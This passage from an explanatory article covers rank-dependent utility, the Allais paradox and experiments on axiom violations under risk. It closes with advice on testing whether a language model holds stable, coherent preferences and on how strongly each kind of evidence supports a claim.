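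An Allais pattern does not necessarily mean that a model has no real preferences, because rank-dependent utility, an alternative to expected utility, allows the pattern with stable preferences. It sorts a lottery's outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, applies a weighting function w to the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. An outcome's weight is the increase in the value of w when its probability is included.

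Keep the utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 from before, and let w(0.10) = 0.18, w(0.11) = 0.19, w(0.99) = 0.92 and w(1) = 1. Then:

- 1A: 1 × 0.8 = 0.80
- 1B: 0.18 × 1 + (0.92 − 0.18) × 0.8 = 0.772
- 2A: 0.19 × 0.8 = 0.152
- 2B: 0.18 × 1 = 0.18

This chooser takes 1A and 2B. The 1% chance of nothing in 1B has a weight of 0.08, while the extra 1% chance of winning in 2A adds only 0.01. Allais defended the pattern on similar grounds, arguing that certainty can be worth a lower expected payoff. The chooser still ranks all lotteries without cycles and never picks a lottery that is worse than another at every level of payoff.

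According to a well-known argument, anyone who violates expected utility theory will end up accepting a series of choices that leaves them worse off for certain. *there are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim proves it. The best-known one, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, links the axioms to expected utility but doesn't show what happens to people who reject an axiom. Showing that they will end up worse off requires further assumptions about how they handle a series of choices.

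People often stand by choices that violate an axiom, too. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) first asked participants whether they wanted choices made for them according to each of four axioms. One was branch independence, the principle behind common-consequence problems. Under this axiom, changing an outcome shared by two lotteries must not change the preference between them. The participants then made 20 choices between lotteries, saw their choices next to their views on the axioms, and could revise either.

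The researchers counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person kept violating the axiom and did not endorse it. Roughly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could classify about half of the people in the sample. Of these, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% violated axioms only by mistake and 52% violated at least one axiom intentionally.

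Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on this. In 2022, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that many people endorsed the axioms and changed their choices to match, while Humphrey and Kruse later found that people often kept their original choices. Herweg and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck made the axioms look too attractive by presenting them beside nonsensical ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck also let people revise their choices only if they had endorsed an axiom and then violated it. Herweg and colleagues, however, chose lotteries in which a person might want to violate an axiom to avoid regret, so their 70% figure may not apply to violations in general.

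One could run the same three stages with a language model, but its endorsement of an axiom would be weak evidence, since models are trained on textbooks that endorse it. A model that kept choosing 1A and 2B after being shown that these choices violate the axiom would be more interesting. The researcher should also invite the model to reconsider choices that already satisfy the axiom, because some models may change any answer when asked to reconsider it.

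Independence may not even be the axiom of expected utility that people violate most. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, gave each participant 50 budgets to divide among three securities, each paying out in one of three equally likely states. They measured how much they had to shrink the budgets for the choices to fit some utility function, then one that also respected stochastic dominance, and then expected utility.

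With a tolerance of 5%, the choices of 63.1% of participants fitted some utility function, but only 28.0% also respected dominance. Expected utility fitted 16.1%. So 72% failed the basic requirements of fitting a utility function and respecting dominance, and only about 12% met those but failed expected utility. For 85.1% of participants, the departure from the basic requirements was larger than the further departure from expected utility. The experiment used three equally likely states, with nothing like Allais's 1% chance of winning nothing, so it may understate violations of independence near certainty. It still makes sense to check a model for cycles and dominated choices before an Allais test, because if it fails those checks, neither expected utility nor rank-dependent utility can explain its answers.

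### What one can claim

If a language model violates the independence axiom in a stable way, a researcher should be able to predict its new choices. The researcher can fit rank-dependent utility to half of the items and test whether it predicts choices on the other half, across wordings and option orders. If the violation appears only under some option orders, the choices don't reflect a stable preference.

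Claims should name the model version, the reasoning setting and the type of problem. The word "coherent" needs evidence from more than one way of asking. These wordings go about as far as each kind of evidence allows:

| Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|
| Consistent answers to the original problems | "The model answered Allais's problems consistently." |
| Shift on the original only, while people show one on the variants too | "The model's human-like answers to Allais's problems did not carry over to new versions, which suggests recall." |
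| No shift on many variants, with choices too one-sided to move | "We found no Allais shift, but could not have detected a moderate pull towards certainty." |
| No shift on many variants, with the model close to indifference | "The model's choices were consistent with the independence axiom on these problems." |
| The same, and one utility function predicts choices on new items | "Expected utility describes the model's choices between lotteries of this type." |
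| A stable shift that predicts choices on new items | "The model has a consistent preference for certainty that violates expected utility theory." |
| One utility function fits choices, prices, wordings and settings | "The model has coherent preferences over the kinds of outcomes tested." |
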